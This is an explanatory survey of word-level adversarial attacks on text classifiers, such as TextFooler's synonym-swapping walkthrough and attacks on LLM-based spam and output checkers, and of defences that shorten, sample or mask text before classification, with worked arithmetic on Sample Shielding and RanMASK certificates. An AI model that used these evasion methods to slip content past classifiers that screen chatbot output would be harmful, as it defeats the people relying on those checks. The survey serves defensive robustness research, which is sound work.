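# Shortening and filtering text before classification as a defence against adversarial word changes

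## What is a word-level attack, and what does it mean to shorten or filter a text before classifying it?

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into a fixed set of categories, such as positive or negative film reviews, spam or ordinary mail, or business or sports news. Companies also use classifiers to check chatbot output. *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text* (Chandler, 2025) describes a bank that would check each chatbot reply for anything resembling financial advice before the customer sees it. Most classifiers in this field are neural networks that learn from labelled examples. They return a probability for each category, and the most probable category becomes the label.

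Swapping a few words in a text for near-synonyms can change the label a classifier gives it, even when any human reader would keep the same label. This is a word-level attack, and the altered text is called an adversarial example. Many defences retrain the classifier to withstand such changes. Others leave the classifier alone and instead shorten the text, summarise it or strip out some of its words before classification, in the hope of removing the harmful changes.

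### TextFooler, step by step

The usual test attack is TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019). *ZeroGAR* (2026), a benchmark for models that classify texts joined in a network, still uses it as its main word-level attack. An attacker can use TextFooler without knowing how the classifier works internally, and only needs to send the classifier texts and read the label and probabilities it returns.

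Take an invented film review:

> A slow start, but the acting is superb and the ending is deeply moving.

Suppose the classifier gives "positive", the correct label, a probability of 0.92. TextFooler first measures how much each word contributes to that figure. It deletes one word, runs the classifier again, and records how far the probability of the correct label y has fallen:

I(w) = f(x)_y − f(x without w)_y

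With invented probabilities, the scores might look like this:

| Word deleted | Probability of "positive" without it | Importance I(w) |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| moving | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| deeply | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| ending | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| acting | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| start | 0.93 | −0.01 |
| slow | 0.96 | −0.04 |

The ranking leaves out words such as "the" and "is", because replacing them tends to break the grammar. If deleting a word flips the label by itself, the score also includes the rise in the new label's probability. With only two labels, this rise equals the fall in the original label's probability, so the score doubles. No single deletion flips the label here.

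The attack then looks for substitutes, starting with "superb". It draws up to 50 candidates from a table of word embeddings (lists of numbers that place words of similar meaning close together), each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the original word. It discards candidates that are a different part of speech or that change the sentence's meaning too much, as measured by a separate sentence-comparison model.

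Say three candidates survive for "superb". With "excellent" the probability of "positive" is 0.89, with "splendid" 0.77 and with "terrific" 0.58. All three stay above one half, so the label stands, and TextFooler keeps the most damaging word, "terrific", and goes on to "moving". There "touching" gives 0.54, "stirring" 0.47 and "affecting" 0.43. Two of these flip the label. TextFooler now takes whichever of the two leaves the sentence closer in meaning to the original, even if the other would push the probability lower. Suppose that is "stirring". The search stops, with two words of fourteen changed:

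> A slow start, but the acting is terrific and the ending is deeply stirring.

The classifier now labels a favourable review negative.

Jin and colleagues got much the same effect on real data when they attacked BERT, a language model from Google that researchers commonly adapt into classifiers. On MR, a collection of one-sentence film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5% with 16.7% of the words changed. On IMDB, where the reviews average 215 words, it fell from 90.9% to 13.6%. TextFooler changed only 6.1% of the words there, using about 1,134 queries per review. Most of the drop in accuracy depends on the ranking step. When the team changed the same share of words but chose them at random, accuracy on MR fell only to 68.3%.

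It is less certain how many of these altered texts keep their label. Jin and colleagues asked volunteers to classify a shuffled set of original and altered texts from MR, and the labels for the two versions agreed 92% of the time. In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) reported lower figures from their own annotators, who found that 69% of TextFooler's texts kept the original label on MR and 80% did on AG News, a set of news items in four topics. Some of the "errors" in attack experiments are therefore reasonable readings of a text whose meaning has changed, so the scores make classifiers look somewhat weaker than they are.

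### Other ways to alter a text

PWWS (probability weighted word saliency) also replaces words with synonyms, but it sets the order by combining each word's importance with the damage its most harmful synonym would do, so a moderately important word can be replaced first if it has a very harmful synonym. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow, 2025) describes BERT-Attack as taking its substitutes from BERT's predictions for each position in the sentence. These substitutes fit their context well but may not be synonyms. In an example from *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026), a closely related attack called BAE changes a "powerful" piece of filmmaking to a "short" one.

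DeepWordBug finds the important words in a text and inserts, deletes or swaps characters inside them, so that "superb" might become "supreb". TextBugger chooses among character edits, look-alike spellings and near-synonyms for each important word. Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, note that a spelling checker catches character edits easily. Near-synonyms are harder to catch because a replacement such as "terrific" for "superb" is spelled correctly.

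All of these attacks can overwrite words of the original, whereas an insertion attack leaves them in place and adds misleading or padding text around them. Goyal and colleagues give AddSent and AddAny as early examples. Even a very small addition can work. Xu and colleagues found that classifiers repeatedly filed business stories under technology after the single word "online" was inserted. Larger systems are also vulnerable. In *When Efficiency Backfires*, Sun, Chen and Li (2026) cut the accuracy of chains of language models by up to 84.6% by appending optimised strings to queries. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) discusses inserted passages that mislead language models acting as judges of relevance.

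A defence that removes text recovers the original if it cuts exactly what an insertion attack added. It cannot undo a substitution, because if an attack has replaced "superb" with "terrific", cutting "terrific" does not bring back "superb".

### How researchers measure the damage

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked texts that a system classifies correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share it still classifies correctly once the attacker has altered them. The attack success rate relates the two:

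attack success rate = (clean accuracy − accuracy under attack) / clean accuracy

Dividing by clean accuracy excludes the texts that the classifier already got wrong, which don't need to be attacked. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025) reports that BGE-M3, a text-embedding model, had a clean accuracy of 93.36% on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, and 6.59% under TextFooler. The attack's success rate is therefore (93.36 − 6.59) / 93.36, or 92.94%.

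An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without the model's accuracy on unaltered inputs and the number of attempts. Gidatkar and colleagues report that BERT-Attack had a 0% success rate against RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, and call this remarkable robustness. But RoBERTa got only 35% of the unaltered inputs right in that test, so there were only seven to attack. An attack that works a third of the time would fail on all seven in about one test out of seventeen.

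These measures all depend on which attacks the evaluators tried. Certified robustness instead means a proof that changing up to a stated number of words cannot alter the prediction, though sometimes the proof holds only with a stated probability. *S-GBT* (2026) is a recent attempt to provide such guarantees against word substitution.

### How exposed undefended classifiers are now

Ordinary classifiers still fail against TextFooler years after it appeared. Wang and Lin attacked the whole SST-2 test set of 1,821 sentences, where earlier work had often used a sample. TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 91.54% to 6.59%, RoBERTa's from 93.79% to 7.80%, and that of the newer DeBERTa from 95.22% to 8.57%. TextBugger did less harm but still left all three below 40%. The best training method in the comparison, which makes the model's probabilities less extreme, raised accuracy under TextFooler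 to between 43% and 56%, so the models still misclassified roughly half of the texts.

Newer attacks search for replacements differently. Singh and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which combines sets of word replacements to produce new ones, and reduced BERT's accuracy from 84.2% to 19.5% on MR and from 95.1% to 73.2% on AG News. Their method does not require a replacement to be the same part of speech or the altered sentence to stay similar to the original. It changed about a fifth of the words in each MR review, producing phrases like "cascade over per screen". The MR result therefore shows what a fairly careless attacker can do, but is weaker evidence about changes a reader would miss. *SEP-Attack* (2026) relies on transfer, in which texts written to fool one model also fool another, and reports success rates close to 100% on IMDB against BERT and two older kinds of network.

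Changing a single word is often enough for an attack to succeed. Xu and colleagues, mostly at MIT (preprint January 2024, journal version July 2025), examined successful attacks on BERT by existing methods. They found that 17.0% of TextFooler's successes on AG News and 49.2% on MR changed only one word. They then built an attack limited to one word, which succeeded against BERT in 82% to 94% of cases across four datasets. Annotators judged that its texts kept their original label more often than TextFooler's did, with 93% keeping it on MR.

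For each of the roughly 30,000 words in BERT's vocabulary, the team computed the share of correctly classified texts that could be misclassified if that word replaced another word in the text. For the top 0.1%, about thirty words, this share was as high as 38.7% on AG News and 49.4% on MR. These figures include replacements that change a text's meaning or make it less fluent, so they are an upper limit on usable attacks. Preparing the one-word attack also requires access to the classifier's gradients, which measure how its output responds to small changes in its input. An attacker who can only query the classifier would need a leaked list of the most harmful words, a scenario the team suggests.

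Large language models can also classify text, usually with only an instruction to label it, and older attacks work less well against them. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, both released in 2024, on detecting spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. PromptAttack, an earlier method that uses typos, synonyms and unguided paraphrase, succeeded in at most 1.2% of cases. The researchers then used language models to work out why the target had chosen its label and to rewrite the text accordingly, over up to eight rounds of feedback. This succeeded in 47% to 97% of cases on GPT-4o and 61% to 100% on Llama. These attacks are not word-level attacks because they rewrite whole messages. A language model also judged whether the meaning had survived, and the researchers found the Llama judge too lenient with some shortened versions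 from a simpler variant of their method.

Researchers also continue to test word-level attacks on language models. *SEP-Attack* reports success rates of 38.7% and 65.0% in two tests on a Llama model, and *PivotAttack* (2026), which uses only the final label, includes small versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 among its targets. Larger models thus seem harder to fool with small edits, but not immune to them. Smaller classifiers remain in use partly because they can be more accurate. In Wang and Lin's preliminary tests, Llama3-8B and Phi3-3.8B were less accurate on unattacked texts than BERT and its successors.

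### Filtering the text first

Write f for the classifier and x for the text. An undefended system computes f(x). A system with an input filter computes f(R(x)), where R is any step that turns x into a shorter or reduced text. The keep fraction p is the share of the words or sentences that R passes on. Four kinds of filter, applied to the attacked review from above, might give the following:

| Filter R | What it does | What the classifier receives |
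|---|---|---|
| Random deletion | Keeps each word or drops it by chance, here with seven of fourteen left (p = 0.5) | slow start acting is the ending deeply |
| Summarising | Writes a shorter version, or picks out whole sentences from a longer text | Strong acting and a powerful ending outweigh a slow start. |
| Keeping selected words | Scores the words by some rule and passes on the best, here five (p = 0.36) | slow acting terrific ending stirring |
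| Masking suspect words | Looks for words that an attacker may have planted and blanks them out | A slow start, but the acting is (blank) and the ending is deeply (blank). |

The outputs are invented, but they differ in the ways that real filters' outputs do. Random deletion removed both of the attacker's words. A second draw could keep both, so such systems usually classify many random versions and take a vote. The summary replaced the attacker's words with new ones, which may or may not be easier for the classifier to handle. Selection by importance kept both of the attacker's words, because the attacker had also targeted important words. Masking removed both, on the generous assumption that the detector could tell "terrific" from an adjective the attacker hadn't changed, and left a sentence with hardly any praise in it.

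There are two ways to test such a system. In a fixed attack test, the experimenter takes a text x′ that already fools the undefended classifier, so that f(x′) is wrong, and checks whether f(R(x′)) is right. In an adaptive attack, the attacker targets the whole defended system by searching for an x′ that makes f(R(x′)) wrong, for instance by sending every trial version through the filter.

The gap between the two can be very large, because adversarial texts are often fitted closely to the model they were made to fool. Jin and colleagues altered IMDB reviews to fool a small convolutional network, then gave them to an undefended BERT, which classified 90.2% of them correctly. When TextFooler attacked BERT directly on the same dataset, accuracy was 13.6%.

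## Why might a shorter text be harder to attack?

An input filter R protects a text x against an altered version x′ when the classifier f gives both filtered versions the correct label y:

f(R(x)) = f(R(x′)) = y

The simplest way to meet this condition is for R to turn both versions into the same output. The classifier then gives both the same label, and the only remaining risk is that it mislabels the shortened text. Suppose a filter cuts the film review from the previous section down to "the acting is superb". If an attacker changes only "moving" to "stirring", the attack has no effect because the filter discards either word, but a change to "superb" would still reach the classifier.

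Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) also point out in *Robust Encodings* that the number of versions an attacker can choose from grows exponentially with the length of the text. If each of the review's fourteen words can take five forms, there are 5¹⁴, or about 6.1 billion, versions. A filter that always passes on the same five positions leaves only 5⁵, or 3,125, different texts that can reach the classifier, which is the basic case for shortening. However, each of the five remaining words now has more influence on the label.

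### Stability and fidelity

Jones and colleagues designed their filter to resist typing errors, but their two requirements for it, stability and fidelity, apply equally to shortening. Stability is the extent to which a filter gives a text and all its altered versions the same output. Fidelity is the extent to which a classifier that sees only the output remains accurate on ordinary texts. A filter needs both, because one that turned every text into a blank page would be perfectly stable but useless, and one that changed nothing would have perfect fidelity but hardly any stability.

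Their system groups words instead of dropping them. The typo "aut" could stand for "at" or "aunt", so full stability requires those two words to share one code, which prevents the classifier from telling them apart. The team compromised by keeping common words distinct and accepting some instability for rare ones. With BERT as the classifier, the system averaged 71.3% accuracy over six tasks. A text counted as correct only if no permitted combination of typos could change the answer.

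Deletion is a cruder way to achieve stability. Once a filter drops a word, the attacker's choice of synonym no longer matters, but whatever the original word contributed is lost too. How much this loss matters depends on the task. Jones and colleagues illustrate this with numbers. A system that only has to tell odd from even can treat 2 and 6 alike, but one that has to give the remainder after division by 3 cannot. Similarly, a business story usually contains many words that mark it as business, whereas losing one "not" can reverse the meaning of a review. In *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023) offer this as the reason a defence based on random deletion worked well on news topics but not on their other tasks.

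### Can a sample miss the attacker's words?

Attackers who want to preserve a text's meaning change few of its words. Rusert and Srinivasan (2022), in *Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest*, report a figure of about 10% in their tests, and reason that a small sample of the text is likely to leave out the changed words. Their defence, Sample Shielding, classifies many random samples of the text and combines the results by vote.

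A short calculation tests this reasoning. If a text has n words, of which the attacker altered m, and the filter keeps s words at random, the chance that the sample contains no altered word is

P(none) = C(n − m, s) / C(n, s)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways of choosing b items from a. The table uses a keep fraction of about 0.3, as Rusert and Srinivasan did, and the average text lengths they give for three datasets, with one word in ten altered. The SST-2 row follows Gidatkar and colleagues, who found that TextFooler changed 22% of the words in inputs averaging nine words.

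| Dataset | Words (n) | Altered (m) | Kept (s) | Chance that the sample has no altered word | Average number of altered words in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 9 | 2 | 3 | 42% | 0.7 |
| AG News | 43 | 4 | 13 | 22% | 1.2 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 157 | 16 | 47 | 0.2% | 4.8 |
| IMDB | 215 | 21 | 64 | 0.04% | 6.3 |

The chance that a sample contains no altered words is roughly (1 − p)^m, where p is the share of words sampled and m is the number of altered words. It therefore depends mainly on how many words were altered and hardly at all on their share of the text. Jin and colleagues needed to change only about thirteen words per IMDB review, but even with so few changes the chance is only 0.9%. Almost every sample of a long text therefore contains altered words. Sampling also doesn't dilute them, because on average they make up the same share of the sample as of the full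 text.

A majority vote is correct only if more than half of the samples are classified correctly. With a keep fraction of 0.3, a sample leaves out a single altered word 70% of the time, but if there are two, it leaves out both slightly less than half the time. Samples without altered words could therefore form a majority only when the attack changes one word. One-word changes made up about half of TextFooler's successful attacks on the short reviews of MR, but far fewer on AG News.

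In a fixed attack test with TextFooler, sampling words raised BERT's accuracy from 1% to 74.4% on IMDB and from 18.7% to 75.5% on AG News. If Sample Shielding worked by leaving out the altered words, it should have done far worse on IMDB than on AG News. Rusert and Srinivasan also found that accuracy fell as they increased the keep fraction, and inferred that larger samples contain more altered words. But a larger sample is also closer to the exact text that the attacker constructed, so accuracy would also fall if the protection came from disturbing that text.

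### A label that has only just flipped

TextFooler stops as soon as the label changes. Gupta and colleagues describe the attack as a series of small steps, each of which lowers the probability of the correct label, until the text crosses the decision boundary, where the classifier switches from one label to another. The invented review ended just past this boundary, with a probability of 0.47 for "positive". A further change, such as deleting words, may move a text this close to the boundary back across it.

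Shortening should do less harm to the classification of an unattacked text than to that of an attacked one, because an unattacked text usually lies further from the classifier's decision boundary. Experiments on images support this. In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023), random changes about ten times as large as the smallest successful attack flipped the label of a cat picture in 4.15% of 2,000 trials, and that of an aeroplane picture in 0.2%. The boundary lay close to each picture in only one or a few directions, which random changes almost always miss but deliberate attacks are designed to find. The comparison with text is loose because words, unlike pixels, cannot change by tiny amounts.

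Wang, Xiong and He (2021), in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, ran a similar test on text. They took 1,000 AG News items that a small convolutional network had classified correctly, attacked them with TextFooler, and then replaced random words with a marker for "unknown word". With 40% of the words masked, the network correctly classified over 90% of the unattacked items and about half of the attacked ones. Masking the attacker's words by chance cannot explain that recovery. If an item of 38 words, the average length in their data, contains four altered words, masking fifteen words at random covers all four only about 2% of the time. One attacked item shown in the paper also fits the boundary explanation, because the network gave its wrong label a probability of only 54.2%, after giving the correct label 99.0% on the original.

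Altering an attacked text again can undo the attack without removing any words. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Adversarial Texts through Perturbation*, swapped synonyms into suspect texts or translated them into another language and back, and recovered the correct label for about 80% of them. *The Best Defense is Attack* (2023) runs an adversarial attack on the attacked text to change its wrong label.

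A vote over randomly shortened samples of an attacked text helps only if deletion weakens the attack more than it weakens the remaining evidence for the correct label. Being close to the decision boundary is not enough. Suppose a classifier gives each word a score and labels a text positive if the total is above zero, and an attack has lowered the total for a favourable review to −0.4. If a filter keeps each word with a probability of one half, the average total across samples is −0.2. Any one sample may fall on either side of zero, but the average is still negative, so a vote over many samples will tend to confirm the wrong label.

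Wang and colleagues suggest why this might happen in real networks, which do more than add up scores. An attack chooses each replacement with the earlier ones in place, so the replacements work together, and removing or changing some can make the others ineffective. This is a plausible explanation of their masking result, but the experiment did not measure how the words interacted.

An attacker can also keep changing the text after the classifier has switched to the wrong label. In *ADDMU*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2022) changed several attacks so that they stopped only when the classifier was confident in the wrong label, with a probability of at least 0.9 on most datasets. Human raters scored how well the altered texts kept their meaning on a scale of 1 to 5, and the average on SST-2 fell only from 3.96 to 3.90. Two of the best existing methods for detecting attacked texts did worse than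 random guessing against the changed attacks. Yin and colleagues did not test input filters, but a filter that relies on the attack having stopped early would presumably lose much of its effect too.

### The attacker changes the words that matter

Many filters are supposed to remove the unimportant parts of a text. A summariser drops side remarks, and a word selector drops words with low scores. But TextFooler replaces the most important words first, so a filter that ranks words in a similar way will tend to keep the words the attacker changed.

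A filter that tends to keep altered words can increase their share of the text. If it cuts a 215-word review to 64 words and keeps all 21 altered words, their share rises from 10% to 33%. The discarded words may include weak evidence for the correct label, such as a passing compliment the attacker didn't change. Random deletion avoids this bias because, on average, it removes altered and unaltered words at the same rate.

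Removing peripheral text makes more sense against insertion attacks, where the harmful text may be peripheral. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reformulation is All You Need* that summarising can defend against backdoor triggers, which are words or phrases that an attacker has trained a classifier to associate with a chosen label. A summary can drop the extraneous content that may contain a trigger. This works only if the summariser treats the trigger as extraneous, and an attacker can try to write one that looks central to the text.

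A filter that removes peripheral content can help against substitutions in two ways. It may happen to drop an altered word, for instance because the replacement is so odd that it no longer seems relevant. It may also reword what it keeps. If a summariser writes "strong acting" whether the review called the acting "superb" or "terrific", both versions end up with the same wording, much as grouped words do in the system of Jones and colleagues. In that case the rewording protects the text, and a full-length paraphrase might work just as well.

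### Less text, new wording or chance

Accuracy can improve after shortening because the classifier receives less text, because the wording is different, or because of random variation, usually combined with a vote. Most proposed filters combine at least two of these causes. Separating them requires comparisons that change only one at a time and use the same classifier and attacked texts throughout.

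| Possible cause | Comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| Less text | The full text against a version with words or sentences cut by a fixed rule, and nothing reworded |
| New wording | The original text against a paraphrase of the same length, or extracted sentences against a written summary of the same length |
| Random variation | A fixed selection of words against a random one of the same size, with a single random version and a vote over many tested separately |

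Experiments by Jiang and colleagues show why these controls matter. They used GPT-4o to paraphrase, summarise or back-translate AG News items that had fooled RoBERTa. TextFooler had reduced the classifier's accuracy from 91.7% to 4.7%, and each method raised it above 75%. Paraphrasing and back-translation are not meant to shorten text, so new wording seems to account for most of the recovery. Jiang and colleagues also report that summarising consistently did best, so shortening may also help. But a summary may also change the wording more than a paraphrase does, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of length.

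Wang and colleagues come closer to a controlled comparison. At the same rates, replacing random words with synonyms recovered more attacked texts than masking them did, and it did less damage to unattacked ones. They also tested FGWS, an earlier method that replaces rare words with common synonyms by a fixed rule. In a fixed attack test with TextFooler on IMDB, FGWS raised BERT's accuracy from 9.5% to 83.0%, while random synonym replacement with a vote over 25 versions reached 89.1%. The two methods differ in more than their use of chance, so the six-point gap only roughly indicates how much random variation adds. When the team varied the number of versions on AG News, accuracy was lowest with a single version and levelled off at around ten.

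## Does deleting words at random and taking a vote protect a classifier?

Sample Shielding (Rusert and Srinivasan, 2022) classifies k random samples of a text, each containing a fraction p of its words or sentences, and takes a majority vote of the results. The classifier doesn't need retraining, so a website could also use the method with a classifier rented from another company.

TextFooler sends hundreds of nearly identical texts to its target, which a website would easily detect. Rusert and Srinivasan therefore assume an attacker who searches for word changes using a private copy of the site's classifier and submits only the finished text. In one set of experiments, the private copy lacks Sample Shielding, which makes this a fixed attack test. In the other, the attacker knows about the defence and runs it on the private copy too.

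The experiments covered three classifiers (BERT and two older networks, a CNN and an LSTM), three datasets (IMDB, Yelp and AG News) and four attacks (TextFooler, BERT-Attack, PWWS and TextBugger). The keep fraction was 0.3 throughout. The fixed test used 1,000 texts per dataset and 100 samples per text. The informed-attacker test used only 100 texts and 30 samples, because an informed attacker has to run the classifier k times for every query.

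These are the fixed-test results for BERT under TextFooler, with clean accuracy first in each cell and accuracy under attack second:

| Dataset | No defence | Sampling sentences | Sampling words |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 91.3% / 1.0% | 91.5% / 78.1% | 86.8% / 74.4% |
| Yelp | 100% / 5.9% | 98.6% / 74.8% | 93.5% / 69.9% |
| AG News | 99.6% / 18.7% | 96.4% / 29.6% | 94.5% / 75.5% |

Word sampling brought accuracy under attack to between 60% and 80% in all 36 combinations of classifier, dataset and attack. Sentence sampling worked better for BERT on IMDB and barely reduced its clean accuracy, probably because BERT relies on context that random word deletion destroys. The CNN and the LSTM did better with word sampling on both IMDB and Yelp.

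On AG News, sentence sampling hardly worked for any classifier. The CNN's accuracy under TextFooler was 13.2% with sentence sampling and 77.3% with word sampling. News items in this dataset are often one or two sentences long, so a hundred sentence samples mostly repeat the same few. Many of them still contain the attacker's full combination of changes, and voting among near-identical samples adds little protection.

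Rusert and Srinivasan also varied the fraction of words kept and the number of samples per text, using the LSTM and word sampling. Keeping a fraction between 0.2 and 0.4 worked best, and accuracy dropped sharply only from 0.6 upwards. More samples helped up to about 90 per text on IMDB and about 50 on AG News. Taking consecutive stretches of text instead of random words lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Replacing the majority vote with a small neural network trained only on unattacked texts lowered accuracy under attack, except for the LSTM on Yelp, where it helped. Adding attacked texts to the network's training data generally gave better results. For the CNN on Yelp, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 64.9% with the majority vote to 72.2% with the network trained on both kinds of text.

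### Why the same attack leaves 18% in one test and 80% in another

When the informed attacker ran TextFooler against a private copy of BERT protected by Sample Shielding, accuracy on 100 IMDB reviews fell from 81% to 18%. The website then classified 80% of the altered reviews correctly. It used the same classifier and defence as the private copy, but drew new random samples.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose each random sample of an altered review has a 65% chance of getting the correct label. With 30 samples, the wrong label wins a majority about 3% of the time. But TextFooler tries many versions of a review and stops as soon as one gets the wrong label. If it tries 100 versions like this one, there is about a 95% chance that at least one will be mislabelled. The attacker then submits that version, wrongly believing that the last word change caused the error, which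 was really due to an unlucky draw of samples. When the website draws new samples, it gets the right label about 97% of the time.

A defence that always drew the same samples for the same text would have the same flaw as the private copy. Drawing fresh samples gave consistent protection. When Rusert and Srinivasan repeated the vote 100 times on the attacked IMDB reviews, median accuracy stayed above 80% and the lowest accuracy was 75%.

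However, the 80% applies only to an attacker who relies on a single lucky draw. This attacker did worse than one who knew nothing of the defence, since the fixed test had left BERT at 74.4% with word sampling. The gap is approximate because the two tests used different numbers of texts and samples. An informed attacker can always fall back on the ordinary attack, so if knowing about the defence makes the attack weaker, the attacker is using that knowledge badly. A better attacker could check each version with many more samples and keep changing words until the wrong label had a secure lead.

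A related experiment suggests that this would work. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) includes a test of a model trained on texts with randomly masked words. The model was hardest to attack when its answer came from one randomly masked copy of the text, and became more vulnerable as the researchers averaged over more copies. They concluded that the randomness had mostly hidden from the attacker which changes were working, without making the model itself much more robust.

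The 18% from the private copy is therefore the better figure to compare with results for defences that researchers have attacked directly. Rusert and Srinivasan list 22% for RanMASK, a random-masking defence, and 45% for FreeLB++, which retrains the classifier on altered inputs. On AG News, Sample Shielding kept 48%, RanMASK 38% and FreeLB++ 52%. The three defences were tested on different selections of texts, so small gaps mean little, but Sample Shielding no longer looks clearly better than the other two.

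### A guarantee from counting copies

RanMASK replaces randomly chosen words with a blank marker instead of deleting them, so the remaining words keep their positions. Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, and Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) expanded the work into a journal article. The method trains the classifier on masked texts and takes a vote over many randomly masked copies of the input. BERT and RoBERTa suit this method because their original training consisted largely of guessing masked words.

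RanMASK also comes with a certificate, a calculation of how many changed words a particular prediction can withstand. The film review from earlier sections has fourteen words. If every masked copy shows just two of them, there are C(14, 2) = 91 possible copies. If an attacker changes "superb" and "moving", C(12, 2) = 66 copies show neither word. These 66 copies are the same for the original and altered reviews, so the classifier must give each one the same label as before, and only the labels of the other 25 can change.

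Suppose the classifier labels 78 of the 91 original copies correctly. Even if the attack makes it mislabel all 25 copies that show a changed word, 53 correct votes remain, which is more than half. The same count applies to any two words in the review and any replacements for them, so no two-word attack can alter the outcome. With three changed words, 36 copies can change and only 42 correct votes are certain to remain. That is less than half, so the guarantee covers at most two changed words.

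In general, let n be the number of words in the text, s the number left visible and m the number the attacker changes. The share of copies that show at least one changed word is

Δ = 1 − C(n − m, s) / C(n, s)

which is one minus the chance, worked out in the previous section, that a sample has no altered word. Let P be the share of all copies of the unattacked text that receive the correct label. The prediction is safe if

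P − Δ > 1/2

For a single changed word, Δ equals the keep fraction s/n. The method must therefore hide more than half of the text to guarantee anything. At Sample Shielding's keep fraction of 0.3, the same argument could give a guarantee against one changed word but, by the earlier sampling arithmetic, never two.

The argument makes no assumption about how the attacker chooses replacements. Earlier certified defences for text needed the attacker's list of synonyms in advance, whereas this one also covers misspellings and unrelated words. Zeng and colleagues say that it extends in theory to inserted words. It does not cover deleted words, because the defender cannot know which words are missing.

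Real texts have too many possible copies to check them all, so for each certificate the team classified 5,000 random copies and calculated a lower limit for P that holds with 95% confidence. The guarantee therefore holds with the same confidence.

### How far to trust the published certificates

The next table gives some of Zeng and colleagues' results with RoBERTa. The median is the largest number of changed words for which they report a guarantee on at least half of the test texts. A dash means they did not test that rate.

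| Words masked | AG News: clean accuracy | AG News: reported median | SST-2: clean accuracy | SST-2: reported median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 91.2% | 1 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 | 84.3% | 1 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 81.4% | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 49.6% | none |
| 95% | 85.8% | 5 | – | – |

With 90% of the words masked, RoBERTa could still sort news into topics, but its accuracy on film reviews was no better than chance. The sentiment of a review may depend on a single word such as "love", which is hidden in nine copies out of ten at that masking rate. My example review, with 78 correct votes from two visible words, was therefore optimistic.

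The reported medians also look one word too high. With 40% of the words masked, any given word is visible in 60% of the copies. Changing that word could alter the votes of all those copies, which leaves at most 40% of the votes certain. The rule therefore cannot guarantee the result against even one changed word, yet the reported median is one. The procedure printed in the article explains the discrepancy. It starts at zero changed words, adds one after each successful check, and returns the first number that fails, which is one more than the last number that passed. If the team's code did the same, the headline results of five words on AG News and two on SST-2 should be four and one.

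A second problem is that Zeng and colleagues use a looser rule than P − Δ > 1/2. Because an attack can only take away votes that were correct to begin with, they multiply Δ by β. Among the copies that show a changed word, β is the share the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. This is valid if β is known, but β depends on which words the attacker picks. They replaced β with P, the same share over all copies, after checking that the two were close when the changed positions were random.

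Attackers choose words that influence the result rather than positions at random. Copies that show "superb" are more likely than average to come out positive, so β will tend to be higher than P for the words an attacker wants. By the looser rule's estimate, about 47 of the 91 votes in the example survive three changes, so it certifies three words. If those are the three most informative words, as few as 42 may survive. For a news item of 43 words with four left visible, the looser rule certifies five changes once P reaches about 84%, while the strict rule requires about 90%.

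### Hiding the score from the attacker

Zeng and colleagues also attacked the defended system directly, without the five-word limit. On AG News, TextFooler reduced the accuracy of an undefended RoBERTa to 15.8%, compared with 55.1% for RanMASK with 90% masking. On SST-2, RanMASK with 30% masking raised accuracy under attack only from 5.4% to 12.9%. Masking words more often when a language model rated them unlikely in context raised it to 23.4%. RanMASK also protected longer news items better, with accuracy of 30.4% on those with 11 to 20 words and 66.3% on those with more than 50, but length made no consistent difference on SST-2.

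The results depend heavily on what the attacker sees. A system can return the share of votes for each label, or it can average the classifier's scores over all the copies. With light masking, the copies are nearly identical and almost all vote the same way, so changing one word rarely moves the vote and TextFooler cannot identify which words matter. With only 5% of words masked, a BERT version of RanMASK kept 68.6% accuracy on AG News when it returned votes and 13.2% when it returned averaged scores. Such light masking can't support any certificate, so the 68.6% mostly reflects TextFooler's failure to find the important words. Zeng and colleagues recommend using averaged scores to measure a defence's real effect.

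Other attacks can also be more effective than TextFooler. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) reports that RanMASK kept only 19.8% accuracy on AG News against MAYA, which can rewrite whole phrases as well as single words.

### Filling the blanks back in

Heavy masking leaves a classifier with very few words to use. In *MaskPure*, Gietz and Kalita (2024) instead mask 30% of the words in each of eleven copies of a text and have a language model fill the blanks. An ordinary classifier then labels the completed copies. The classifier needs no retraining, but Gietz and Kalita did train the filling model on texts from each dataset. The method combines random deletion with new wording, so we cannot tell from the results which of the two helps.

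MaskPure was tested with three kinds of output, the strictest of which returned only the winning label. The table lists results for MaskPure and RanMASK on AG News under the TextFooler attack, both with BERT as the classifier.

| System | Averaged scores | Vote shares | Winning label only |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK, 5% masked | 13.2% | 68.6% | – |
| RanMASK, 90% masked | 47.3% | 51.9% | – |
| MaskPure, 30% masked | 53.5% | 69.3% | 84.0% |

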